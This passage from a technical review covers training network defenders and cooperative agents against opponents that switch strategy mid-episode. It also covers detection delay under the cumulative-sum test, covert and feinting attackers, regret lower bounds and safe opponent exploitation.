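Flip-PSRO adapts an existing framework called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It trains a PPO defender against a mixture of opponents, measures the defender against each one, then gives the harder opponents more weight in the next round. A softmax function converts the difficulty scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One version bases difficulty on how often the defender holds the resource for more than half the game, and another raises this target to 70%.

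The table gives average rewards. "One after another" means that the defender trained against each opponent in turn.

| Defender | Against the five training opponents | Against seven unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each opponent | 40.0 | not tested |
| One policy, opponents one after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal weights | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
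| Flip-PSRO, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

Cadet and colleagues emphasise that Flip-PSRO earned twice as much against unseen opponents as training on one opponent after another. Most of that gain comes from mixing the opponents, since mixing them with equal weights already earns 27.2. Choosing the weights with the 50% target adds about 5 points to that, while the 70% target loses about 7.

The unseen opponents are also a mild test. Six of the seven act less often than the training opponents they derive from, which probably explains why the best defender scored slightly higher against them than against its training opponents. The seventh acts in bursts twice as long as in training. The best defender's reward fell to 4.2 against this opponent, and the other three defenders earned between −11.0 and −19.0. These results suggest that the policies transfer well to slower versions of a known attacker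 and badly to a more aggressive one.

When Cadet and colleagues added self-play by putting earlier versions of the defender in the opponent pool, the defender's rewards against the scripted opponents fell. The learned players had settled into a stalemate in which both kept checking the resource and retaking it. Cadet and colleagues suggest that self-play may be more useful in games with more actions.

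Some of the scripts react to the defender's actions, but each follows one fixed rule for the whole episode. *PoolFlip* is therefore evidence about unfamiliar opponents rather than mid-episode switches.

### Policies with a memory

A policy that sees only the current observation must respond in the same way to every attacker that could have produced it. A recurrent policy avoids this by carrying a list of numbers, its hidden state, from step to step:

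hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The function f combines the old hidden state with the new observation oₜ and the agent's last action aₜ₋₁ to produce a new hidden state, which the policy uses to choose an action. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a window of past steps and learns how much weight to give each one. In both designs, the network learns to extract information from the past that raises the reward, which can include clues to the other agent's strategy.

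In an experiment in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), such an estimate improved during play. An agent called POAM uses its own history to summarize its teammates, then predicts from the summary what they observe and do. Late in training, its prediction errors fell as each episode went on, and it gave increasing probability to the actions its teammates took. POAM had new teammates in every episode, but they did not change during the episode.

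That last condition affects what a policy with memory learns. Let b be the probability that the attacker is using strategy 1, and suppose it changes to the other of two strategies with probability c at each step. Before taking in a new observation, an ideal agent would adjust its belief:

b ← (1 − c) b + c (1 − b)

A neural network may never calculate b, but it earns the most reward by acting as if it did. If no training episode contains a switch, c is zero, the adjustment does nothing, and the policy can safely treat an early identification as permanent. With c = 0.02, a belief of 100% falls to 98% before the next observation, and an observation 49 times as likely under the other strategy then lowers it to 50%.

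Training on strategy switches exposes a recurrent policy to states left by an earlier strategy and encourages it to keep updating its initial estimate of the attacker. But if training episodes contain far more switches than real attacks do, the policy may discard useful evidence too quickly.

An agent can erase its memory when that memory becomes misleading. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) describes PACE, an agent that explores to find out how its partners behave. In a cooperative cooking game, the researchers replaced its partners without notice after five of ten episodes. PACE monitored its rewards to detect a change, then cleared its memory and explored again. It succeeded in 43.5% of episodes, compared with 55.3% when the partners stayed the same and 12.0% for a generalist policy. The partners changed only between episodes, and PACE still relied on a detector.

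### Fastap, an algorithm for changes within an episode

*Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) directly addresses changes within an episode. Its algorithm, Fastap, trains agents to cooperate with teammates they do not control. In the tests, a new group of teammates takes over whenever a timer set to a random waiting time runs out.

Fastap first builds up a varied set of teammates and sorts them into clusters, so that two groups that behave alike count as one type. A transformer turns recordings of each group's play into a list of numbers that describes its behaviour. The sorting rule is the Chinese restaurant process, named after a customer who either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. When group k arrives, its prior probability of joining cluster m, which already has nₘ groups, is

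nₘ / (k − 1 + α)

and its prior probability of starting a new cluster is α / (k − 1 + α). A larger α produces more clusters. Fastap multiplies each prior by the probability of the group's recorded actions if it belonged to that cluster.

Suppose the ninth group arrives when two clusters hold 5 and 3 groups, and α is 1. The priors are 5/9 and 3/9 for the existing clusters and 1/9 for a new one. If the group's actions have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 under the existing clusters and 0.02 under a new one, the probability of a new cluster rises from about 11% to about 65%.

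Next, a recurrent network called the context encoder learns to identify the cluster from the episode so far. At step t, it outputs a list of numbers zₜ, the context. Writing z̄ᵐ for the running average of the contexts for cluster m, training minimises

Σₘ E‖zₜᵐ − z̄ᵐ‖² − log det R, where Rᵢⱼ = exp(−κ‖z̄ⁱ − z̄ʲ‖²)

The first term penalises any step at which the context is far from its cluster's average, so the encoder learns to settle on a context early and keep it. Without the second term, the encoder could minimise the first by giving every cluster the same context. With two clusters whose similarity is r, the determinant of R is 1 − r². If the two averages coincide, r is 1, so the determinant is zero and the penalty is infinite. As the averages move apart, r and the penalty both fall towards zero. The constant κ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

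This objective comes from ESCP, a method for a single agent in a changing environment. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2022) developed ESCP in *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* because earlier encoders responded late and erratically to sudden changes.

The context encoder reads the full state and everyone's actions, which are available only in training. Fastap therefore gives each agent a second recurrent encoder that reads only what that agent observes and does. This encoder learns to match the information in the full context and to reconstruct the teammates' observations and actions. After training, the agent chooses its actions using only this encoder. A CAGE-2 defender could in principle use the same arrangement, with the simulator revealing the attacker's moves in training but not during an attack.

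Zhang and colleagues tested Fastap on four tasks. The table shows average returns in level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents must reach food together to collect it. The last four rows show other learning methods, the basic algorithm QMIX and three that extend it.

| Method | Same teammates throughout | New teammates every 5 to 8 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastap | 0.642 | 0.562 | 12% |
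| Fastap without clustering | 0.594 | 0.400 | 33% |
| LIAM | 0.597 | 0.415 | 30% |
| ESCP | 0.618 | 0.404 | 35% |
| ODITS | 0.637 | 0.352 | 45% |
| QMIX | 0.569 | 0.306 | 46% |

With fixed teammates, Fastap and ODITS earn almost the same return. When teammates change within the episode, ODITS loses nearly half its return and Fastap loses an eighth. A benchmark that keeps the same opponent for a whole episode could miss a difference this large between two defenders. Fastap's readiness for switches also did not visibly reduce its return when teammates stayed fixed.

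When the teammates changed every three steps, Fastap's average fell to 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.272. The other methods' results also varied widely, so the ranking of the methods at that rate of change means little.

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about how they trained Fastap. When describing the method, they say that teammates stay the same throughout each training episode and switch only in the tests. When discussing the results, they treat a switch every 5 to 8 steps as the training condition. If training included no switches, Fastap coped with inherited states it had never practised, and the result is due to its fast context encoder. If training did include switches, the experiment is evidence for practising on them.

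A late response also does less harm in the foraging game than in CAGE-2. When the group of teammates changes, agents are left in poor positions that a few moves can correct, whereas machines compromised under one attack strategy stay compromised after the attacker switches to another. As in the OPS-DeMo test, the teammates also have no reason to hide the change.

### Opponent modelling in context

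A transformer trained on play with many opponents can adapt to a new one by reading the moves so far, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It would suit a defender that has no time to retrain during an attack.

Jing et al. (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, apply in-context learning in a method called TAO. They prove that TAO is equivalent to Bayesian posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one opponent at random from its current belief and plays the best response to it. They also prove that TAO converges on the opponent's policy, and they report fast adaptation to opponents that were absent from training. When an attacker switches strategy, however, convergence can leave the defender with strong evidence for the old strategy, which delays recognition of the new one. BPR+ addressed this problem with its floor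 on beliefs. TAO's success against unseen opponents does not show whether it can adapt to a switch.

*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, also from 2024, presents OMIS, which adds planning. One part of OMIS proposes actions, another imitates the opponent, and a third estimates how good a state is. Before acting, OMIS uses all three to search ahead and improve on the proposed action. The researchers report that it adapts more effectively and stably than other methods to unknown, non-stationary opponents in competitive, cooperative and mixed games. "Non-stationary" includes opponents that change only between episodes, so this claim alone does not show that OMIS can handle a mid-episode switch.

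Memory also limits these methods. According to *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024), a longer context lets an agent model more opponents but requires a larger model and more computation to train. The context must reach back far enough for the defender to identify the attacker, but once the attacker switches strategy, the older part describes a strategy no longer in use.

Some later methods adapt over many episodes, which is too slow for a single attack. *CooT* (2025) describes a transformer that adjusted to new partners in the cooking game Overcooked within about 15 episodes. When the researchers switched partners, they also measured recovery in episodes.

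*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to imitate an opponent's average behaviour over the whole history of repeated negotiations, as if the opponent never changed. The researchers prove that the agent can still adapt to a changing opponent over time, but such an average responds slowly to a switch, as it does in Kazari and colleagues' detector for teammates.

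In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model uses the first 20 steps of an episode to identify a teammate's type, then selects a matching policy from a library. The type stays the same throughout the episode, so the test resembles Foley and colleagues' check at step 4 more than it resembles RedSwitch.

The broadest recent evidence, from *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), is discouraging. The paper compares each agent's average return in its first 20 episodes with a partner to that in its last 20. On both of the benchmark's tracks, every method's average improvement was small. A policy that adapted fully within its first episode would also show little improvement on this measure, but the researchers considered overall scores as well and concluded that adaptation was weak. An agent that barely improves over dozens of episodes with one partner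 is unlikely to recover from a mid-episode switch in strategy.

### What breadth costs

A generalist usually gives up some performance against each opponent it covers. In *PoolFlip*, no generalist matched any of the five specialists against that specialist's own opponent. For instance, the generalist with the best average earned 36.8 against the opponent that acts every four steps, while the specialist earned 46.5. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in cooperative games, where a policy trained with every type of teammate was not optimal with all of them. On MiniCAGE, the defender trained on both attackers also did worse against each one than the specialist trained on that attacker.

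These comparisons give the specialists an advantage because the experimenter always picks the right one. The advantage shrinks if the generalist has memory and can identify its opponent.

A more serious problem is that training on many attacks may still leave a policy vulnerable to a new one. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in Go, where the defender starts with superhuman skill, and new adversaries beat all of them. KataGo's developer had already built the first by training the program on hand-constructed positions from the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues built the second by running nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches.

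In the nine-round experiment, each new defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. With at least a small amount of search, the defenders generally beat that adversary and all the earlier ones. Their training data still included games from every previous round, so they didn't forget old attacks. But a new adversary beat the final defender with another form of the ring attack.

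Some new attacks worked differently from the old one. One adversary won 91% of games against a KataGo version trained on ring positions by getting it to give away two stones when the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Training that adversary took only 6% as much computing power as training its victim. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to the training games, but another ring attack still beat the updated program in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

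The transformer version lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it, also at 65,536 positions per move, so the weakness doesn't come from the convolutional design alone. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions where both sides would fail. This is a reason to include scripts and independently trained attackers in a network defender's training pool.

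Training still made the defender harder to beat. One adversary won 81% of games against the final nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% even at 65,536 positions per move, but training it took 26% as much computing power as training the defender.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest ways to generate varied attacks with less computation. They name PSRO, the framework behind Flip-PSRO, as one method that might find weaknesses and remove them through training. They also propose defenders that keep updating while an adversary searches for a weakness, instead of keeping a fixed policy.

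## How fast a switch can be detected, and what an adversary can do about it

However it was trained, a defender can respond to a switch only once its observations differ from what the old strategy would have produced. Results from sequential change detection, a branch of statistics, give a lower limit on how long detecting the switch takes. The limit depends on how rare false alarms must be and how much evidence of the new strategy each observation provides on average.

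### The cumulative-sum test

Let p(x) be the probability of observation x under the attacker's old strategy and q(x) its probability under the new one. In its original form, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test starts at S₀ = 0 and updates at every step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log( q(xₜ) / p(xₜ) ))

Each observation raises the sum Sₜ if it is more likely under the new strategy than the old one, and lowers it if it is less likely. The test raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. DEXTER+C and OPS-DeMo use similar tests that replace the log-ratio with an anomaly score or a prediction error, so they don't need to know q.

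After a switch, each observation adds on average

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

After a switch, the log-ratio averages KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used, and is zero only if the two strategies produce the same distribution. The sum therefore takes roughly h / KL(q ‖ p) steps to climb from 0 to h. Before a switch, the log-ratio averages −KL(p ‖ q), so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

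A betting argument shows why false alarms are rare. At every step, a gambler stakes one new unit on the switch having just happened. From then on, each observation multiplies that stake by q(x)/p(x). While the attacker keeps to p, the average multiplier is Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = 1, so the bets are fair and the stakes are worth n units on average after n steps. The sum reaches h only when the largest stake has grown by a factor of e^h, so the stakes together are then worth at least e^h units. Because the bets are fair and the gambler stakes one unit per step, the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least e^h. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) uses this argument for a related test that tracks the total of the stakes instead of the largest one.

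By the same argument, the chance of a false alarm within n steps is at most n/e^h. With h = 9.21, false alarms are at least 10,000 steps apart on average, and at most 1% of 100-step episodes contain one. The 1% bound is close to the 1.5% that Samaddar and colleagues measured for their transition monitor against Meander.

### Two worked cases

The attacker in the OPS-DeMo example chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. We assume the defender can see the actions. In the first case, the attacker switches to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Each use of the second action then adds log 7 = 1.95 to the sum, each use of the first subtracts 1.95, and the other two change nothing. The divergence is 0.6 × 1.95 = 1.17 nats, so the delay is about 9.21 / 1.17 ≈ 8 steps.

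In the second case, the attacker moves only part of the way, to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The divergence is then

0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = −0.168 + 0.330 ≈ 0.161 nats

and the delay is about 57 steps, more than half of a 100-step episode. The probability that moved is a third of that in the first case, but the delay is seven times as long.

Whether a delay is too long depends on how quickly the attacker can do harm. Suppose the second action is an exploit, and the attacker needs ten of them to reach its goal.

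| New probabilities of the first two actions | Divergence (nats) | Steps to the alarm | Steps to ten exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 1.17 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 57 | 33 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 200 | 50 |

The alarm comes in time for the two large changes but too late for the two small ones. A slower attack gives the defender more time, but the detection delay grows faster than the time gained.

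Accepting more false alarms helps only a little. If the defender allows them ten times as often, h falls by 2.3, which saves 2 steps in the first case and 14 in the second. The defender can also gain something from a more careful choice of h, because e^h is only a lower limit on the time between false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that two older approximations become exact as the strategies approach each other:

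average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / KL(q ‖ p)

average time to a false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / KL(p ‖ q)

In the second case, these give about 79,000 steps between false alarms at h = 9.21, far more than the 10,000 the defender asked for. Lowering h to about 7.1 would still meet that target and cut the delay to about 38 steps, but the alarm would come after the tenth exploit.

In CAGE-2, the losses of a defender that does nothing against B_line give a rough estimate of the time available for detection. If the early losses came at the later rate of 13.1 points per step, they began around step 13. To raise an alarm within 13 steps at h = 9.21, the defender needs at least 0.71 nats of evidence per step, and more to leave time to respond. The defender has less time if the attacker already holds machines on B_line's route.

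### What the optimality results assume

No detector can do much better than CUSUM on its own terms. Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a detector by its worst-case average delay, taken over every possible switching time and every possible history before the switch, among detectors whose false alarms are at least γ steps apart on average. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, recounts, he showed that CUSUM is optimal by this standard in the limit of rare false alarms. Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. The smallest achievable delay is approximately

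log γ / KL(q ‖ p)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, explains the formula in terms of evidence. A detector needs log γ nats of evidence before it stops, and each observation after the change supplies KL(q ‖ p) nats on average.

These results assume that observations are independent, that they follow p before the switch and q after it, that the switch is permanent, and that the detector knows both distributions but not the time of the switch. An attacker gains nothing by choosing that time, because the delays above already assume the worst case for CUSUM, in which its sum is zero at the moment of the switch. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a result by Moustakides that Lorden's criterion is the right one against an adversary that sees the defender's observations and times the switch to maximise the delay.

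If the defender knows how likely a switch is at each step, it can use that as extra evidence. With a constant chance ρ per step and a limit α on the probability of a false alarm, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay as roughly |log α| / (KL(q ‖ p) + |log(1 − ρ)|). A 5% chance per step adds 0.051 nats to the denominator, which would shorten the delay in the second case by about a quarter. An attacker that knew the defender relied on this could wait longer than expected before switching.

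CAGE-2 breaks the independence assumption, since each observation depends on the last one and on the defender's action. Lai extended the theory to dependent data by replacing p(x) and q(x) with probabilities conditional on everything observed so far. The guarantee on false alarms still holds. The delay becomes h / I, where I is the evidence per step, provided that this evidence settles to a steady average. It may not settle within a 100-step attack, because B_line's scans look much like Meander's while its later moves do not, and in that case h / I is only a rough guide to the delay.

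It also fails when the new strategy can produce an observation x that the old one never could. Then p(x) = 0, the log-ratio is infinite, and a single such observation justifies an alarm. This is how the transition monitor could react one step after RedSwitch changed to B_line. If such an observation has a probability of 0.02 per step, the first one takes 50 steps on average to appear, and the defender may do better to add up weaker evidence in the meantime.

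### Hidden actions and unknown strategies

A CAGE-2 defender gets noisy observations of the effects of the attacker's actions. These observations contain no information about the attacker's strategy beyond what the actions contain, and may contain less, so the divergence between the observations under two strategies is at most the divergence between the actions.

Suppose the defender infers the right action 80% of the time, as in the earlier example with OPS-DeMo. In the first case, the divergence falls from 1.17 to 0.63 nats and the delay rises from 8 steps to 15. In the second, the divergence falls from 0.161 to 0.079 nats and the delay rises from 57 steps to 116, which is longer than the episode. If the observation never distinguishes the two actions, the divergence is zero and no detector can detect the switch.

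The defender may also not know q. If it has a library of M possible new strategies, it can average their likelihood ratios, which is the simplest form of what Veeravalli and Banerjee call a mixture-based test. The right strategy then starts with a weight of 1/M, so the test needs log M more nats to reach the same threshold. With five strategies, that adds about one step in the first case and ten in the second. The defender can instead estimate q from the data at every step and use the estimate in the test. Under suitable conditions, both approaches have the same delay as a detector that knows q in the limit of very rare false alarms, but the extra steps still matter in a short episode.

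A detector built for the wrong q can be much slower. Suppose it is built for the first case, but the attacker makes the smaller change in the second. The old favourite is still more common than the second action, so the sum falls by 0.39 per step on average. An alarm then requires a chance run of the second action and takes about 123 steps. A detector built for the smaller change detects the larger one in about 13 steps instead of 8, so designing for the smallest change worth catching is safer. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a robust version of the theory that formalises this by building the test for the least favourable pair of distributions.

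### An attacker that resembles its old strategy

An adversary that knows how the detector works can make its new strategy resemble the old one. Ramtin and colleagues analyse a "covert" adversary, which knows γ, the required time between false alarms, and chooses a new distribution closer to the old one when γ is larger. The detection delay grows only with log γ against a fixed new strategy, but can grow in proportion to γ against this adversary. A real switch can then go unnoticed for about as long as the detector normally runs between false alarms.

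An adversary stays covert only if the product γ · KL(p ‖ q) stays bounded as γ grows. With γ = 10,000 and a product of 1, the divergence is 0.0001 nats, and the formula gives a delay of about 4,600 steps. The analysis favors the defender because it assumes the detector knows the new distribution exactly. It also assumes independent observations.

An attack must be weak to stay covert. In the four-action example, a divergence of 0.0001 lets the attacker move only about 0.4 percentage points of probability from the first action to the second, or one extra exploit in about 240 steps. In a 100-step episode, the attacker can be less covert, since moving 15 percentage points still gives an average detection delay of about 95 steps.

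How much the attacker should hide depends on how harm grows with divergence. Ramtin and colleagues model total harm as the harm per step, KL(p ‖ q)^r with r between 0 and 1, multiplied by the delay before detection. This total is greatest at the edge of covertness, where it grows as γ^(1−r). Smaller changes do more total harm because the evidence they leave shrinks faster than the harm they do per step. This advantage would disappear if harm grew in direct proportion to divergence (r = 1).

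A deadline changes the attacker's best strategy. If the attacker switches with 80 steps left, the four strategies in the table add about 5, 7, 11 and 8 exploits to what the old strategy would have used, counted until the alarm or the end of the episode, whichever comes first. The third is best for the attacker because the fourth is so cautious that the episode ends before it can add as many. An attacker with a deadline should therefore change about as much as it can without being caught before the end. If the defender regularly resets machines, the attacker also has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the resets, which limits how closely it can imitate a harmless strategy.

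### Switching faster than the delay

The attacker can also make a large change briefly instead of a small one. Suppose it alternates between the two strategies of the first case every four steps, beginning with the new one. If the sum starts at zero, four uses of the second action raise it to only 7.8, which is below the alarm threshold, and the next four steps of the old strategy tend to lower it again. The average delay rises from 8 steps to about 39, by which time the attacker has used its new strategy for about 20 steps.

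The defender can also look for regular alternation. Averaged over time, the attacker's actions have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and a detector built for that average would need about 28 steps to detect the alternation. The defender could then learn that the attacker is alternating, but not which strategy is in use now, so a defender with only specialist policies might still not know which one to run.

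Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, observed the problem in two simple video games. Their agent used a recurrent network to estimate, from recent states, how cooperative the other player was, and adjusted its policy to match. The other player alternated between a cooperative and a selfish policy without notice, every 50 to 200 episodes in one game and every 100 to 500 steps in the other. Detection became less accurate when the switches came quickly, and the other player could change again before the agent had noticed the last change and adjusted.

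The paper reports this without accuracy figures, but its settings suggest how the lag arises. In the game with switches every 100 to 500 steps, the network took the last 50 states as input, and each new estimate had a weight of 2% in a running average. Even if the network recognised a new policy immediately, the average would take 34 steps to move halfway to the new estimate. A higher weight would make the average react faster but also follow the network's mistakes more closely.

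Later experiments found an effect in the same direction. Fastap, for example, earned less in the foraging game when its teammates changed more often. That drop reflects both errors in identifying teammates and the difficulty of working with partners who constantly change.

Rapid switching hurts the attacker too, because it spends half its time on a strategy it would otherwise have abandoned. An attack that needs several moves in sequence may also lose its progress if interrupted. In CAGE-2, a defender that cleans up a machine between two bursts of an attack can force the attacker to exploit that machine again.

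### Provoking false alarms

The attacker can also keep its old strategy and imitate a switch. In the first case, using the second action five times in a row triggers an alarm from zero. Raising h by 2.3 makes accidental false alarms ten times rarer, but the attacker needs only one more imitation move, because the probability of a chance run falls exponentially with its length. The guarantee of 10,000 steps assumes that the attacker isn't trying to cause an alarm.

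Whether this is worth five moves depends on what the defender does next. Against Meander, Foley and colleagues' 27-number B_line specialist loses about 2.5 more points per step than the Meander specialist. If a false alarm made the defender use the wrong specialist for eight steps, the attacker would gain about 20 points, while the five moves it gave up would have been worth only about 1 point against a good defender. The 20-point estimate is probably too high, since brief mistakes did little damage in Foley and colleagues' tests. If the defender only responded with a Restore, the attacker would gain one point and use up one of the defender's turns, which is hardly worth five moves.

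A defender that expects feints should therefore consider what an attacker could gain by provoking a response, as well as how often one would be triggered by accident. It can make minor changes on weak evidence and save disruptive or irreversible ones for stronger evidence. But a higher threshold for changing specialist also delays the change after a real switch, so the attacker benefits from the possibility of feints even without using them.

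### Limits on learning against a changing opponent

So far the defender has known both strategies or had a list of candidates. Learning theory asks what a player can achieve when it starts without a model and the opponent may change its policy at will. The usual yardstick is regret, which compares the player's total reward over K episodes with that of the best single policy in hindsight:

Regret(K) = max_μ Σₖ [ V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ) ]

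Here μₖ and νₖ are the player's and the opponent's policies in episode k, and V is the expected reward for the episode. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero.

Doing as well as the best fixed choice is a modest target. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock for half the games and then switches to paper. Over 100 games, the best fixed choice is to always play paper, which brings 50 wins and 50 draws. A player who followed the switch at once would win all 100.

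Even the modest target can be out of reach. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study two-player zero-sum games in which the player sees the state and its own reward but not the opponent's actions. For every episode length H of at least 2 and every number of episodes K, they prove that some game forces any algorithm to have a worst-case regret of at least the order of

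min( √(2^H · K), K )

The game needs at most two states per step, two actions for the player and four for the opponent. Regret grows linearly with the number of episodes, K, until K is on the order of 2^H, which is about a billion for H = 30.

The proof builds a combination lock. The player is rewarded only at the end, and only if it has entered every digit of a secret binary code correctly. The opponent changes its policy in each episode so that the states look random and reveal nothing about the code. The player can therefore only try the 2^H codes one at a time.

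The difficulty remains even when a player can see the opponent's actions. Liu and colleagues prove two lower bounds on regret for players who see these actions but not the policy that produces them. In both, regret is relative to the best fixed Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current state and step alone.

| Opponent | Size of the game | Regret is at least of the order of |
|---|---|---|
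| One fixed, unknown policy that may depend on the whole history | Constant numbers of states and actions | min(K, 2^H) |
| A random choice in each episode from an unknown set of H Markov policies | Numbers of states and actions proportional to H | min(K, 2^H) / H |

The first row covers some mid-episode switches. For example, an attacker that changes strategy after the defender blocks it three times is following a single fixed policy that depends on history. The opponent in the second row resembles an attacker that picks one of a small set of strategies before each episode.

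If the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode, Liu and colleagues can reduce regret against the best Markov policy to the order of √K. A security team that investigates each incident would get only part of this information, because it could reconstruct what the attacker did but not what the attacker would have done in other situations. Liu and colleagues also prove that finding a good policy can take an impractical amount of computation in some games, even if the player knows the rules and the opponent picks from a small, known set of Markov policies.

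These lower bounds prove only that some games are hard. CAGE-2 differs from a combination lock because the defender loses points throughout an episode and partial success counts. A defender with a pre-trained library also starts with some knowledge. The bounds do rule out a general method that learns quickly against every changing opponent, so a defender's success has to depend on something particular about the network or the attackers.

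Ordinary regret also doesn't account for one way an attacker can anticipate the defender. It measures how another policy would have done against the same opponent policies. But if the attacker provoked false alarms only because this defender reacts to them, a different defender would have faced different behaviour. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) therefore studies an opponent whose policy is a response to the learner's, and uses policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what another policy would have earned once the opponent had responded to it.

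### Limiting the loss without detecting anything

A defender can avoid the detection problem by choosing a policy that holds up whatever the attacker does. The minimax policy has the best possible worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, its guaranteed average reward is the minimax value:

V* = max_μ min_ν V(μ, ν)

Liu and colleagues state this guarantee for every attacker policy ν, including those that depend on history. A policy that switches strategy mid-episode is one of these, so the guarantee covers it. The defender doesn't need to detect the switch, so it loses nothing to detection delay or feints.

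If a defender secretly picks Foley and colleagues' Meander specialist in about 97% of episodes and their 27-number B_line specialist in the rest, it loses about 24.6 points on average to either attacker. Always picking the right specialist would save at most about 12 points per episode. On MiniCAGE, the best random mixture of McFadden and colleagues' three defenders loses about 66.7 points to either attacker, and correctly identifying the attacker could save up to 48 of them. A detector is therefore most useful when no available policy is reasonably good against every attacker. Neither table includes an attacker that switches strategy mid-episode, so these results apply only to attackers that keep one strategy per episode.

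A player can also learn to reach the minimax value without seeing the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues' algorithm gives recent experience more weight, and its regret against V* over K episodes grows only as K^(2/3), regardless of how the opponent changes or how many actions the opponent has. The average shortfall per episode therefore halves with every eightfold increase in episodes. However, the bound is informative only when K exceeds roughly H³SA, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states per step and A the number of actions the player has. With 100 steps, 145 actions and only 1,000 states, that is more than 10¹¹ episodes. The algorithm may learn faster in practice, but its guarantee is of no use to a defender in CAGE-2.

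A minimax policy can be needlessly cautious, because it gives up reward that a weak opponent would have allowed. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) characterises how a player in a repeated game can depart from equilibrium play and still be safe. The player can record how much the opponent's mistakes have given it above the minimax value, and later risk no more than that surplus on a policy aimed at the opponent's weaknesses. If the opponent has switched strategy in the meantime, the player loses at most the surplus.

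This protection takes a long time to become useful when switching to the wrong policy can cause large losses. A defender that starts with Foley and colleagues' Meander specialist, whose worst average loss is 24.9 points, gains a surplus of 7.2 points in each episode against Meander. One episode with the B_line specialist risks 244.7 points beyond the guarantee, so the defender would need 34 episodes against Meander before it could safely try that specialist. Against B_line, where switching would help, it never builds up a surplus. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random gains no surplus against an opponent who always plays rock, so the player has no surplus to risk on switching to paper.

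Other methods are more flexible but have weaker guarantees. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of possible strategies that contains the opponent's actual one with high probability, and exploits the opponent once it has enough observations. Its expected payoff stays above the minimax payoff with high probability, but a switch could undermine this guarantee if the set comes from observations of the old strategy. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* searches during play for a compromise between the equilibrium and the best response to its current model of the opponent. It can update the model during play, and it has a proven upper limit on how much an opponent can exploit it. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, warn that methods of this kind are often vulnerable to modelling errors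 and deceptive opponents, and propose a new safety condition to deal with both.

A network defender is unlikely to have an exact minimax policy to start from, because even CAGE-2 has an enormous number of states and the defender cannot see which one it is in. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), a later paper with the same title as Ganzfried and Sandholm's, lets a player start from an approximate equilibrium. Its algorithms guarantee that a player who adapts will do no worse than the worst case of the policy it started with, and the paper tests them on simplified poker. To use this guarantee, a defender would need to know its starting policy's worst case against every attacker, including those that switch, and tests against Meander and B_line alone can't establish that.
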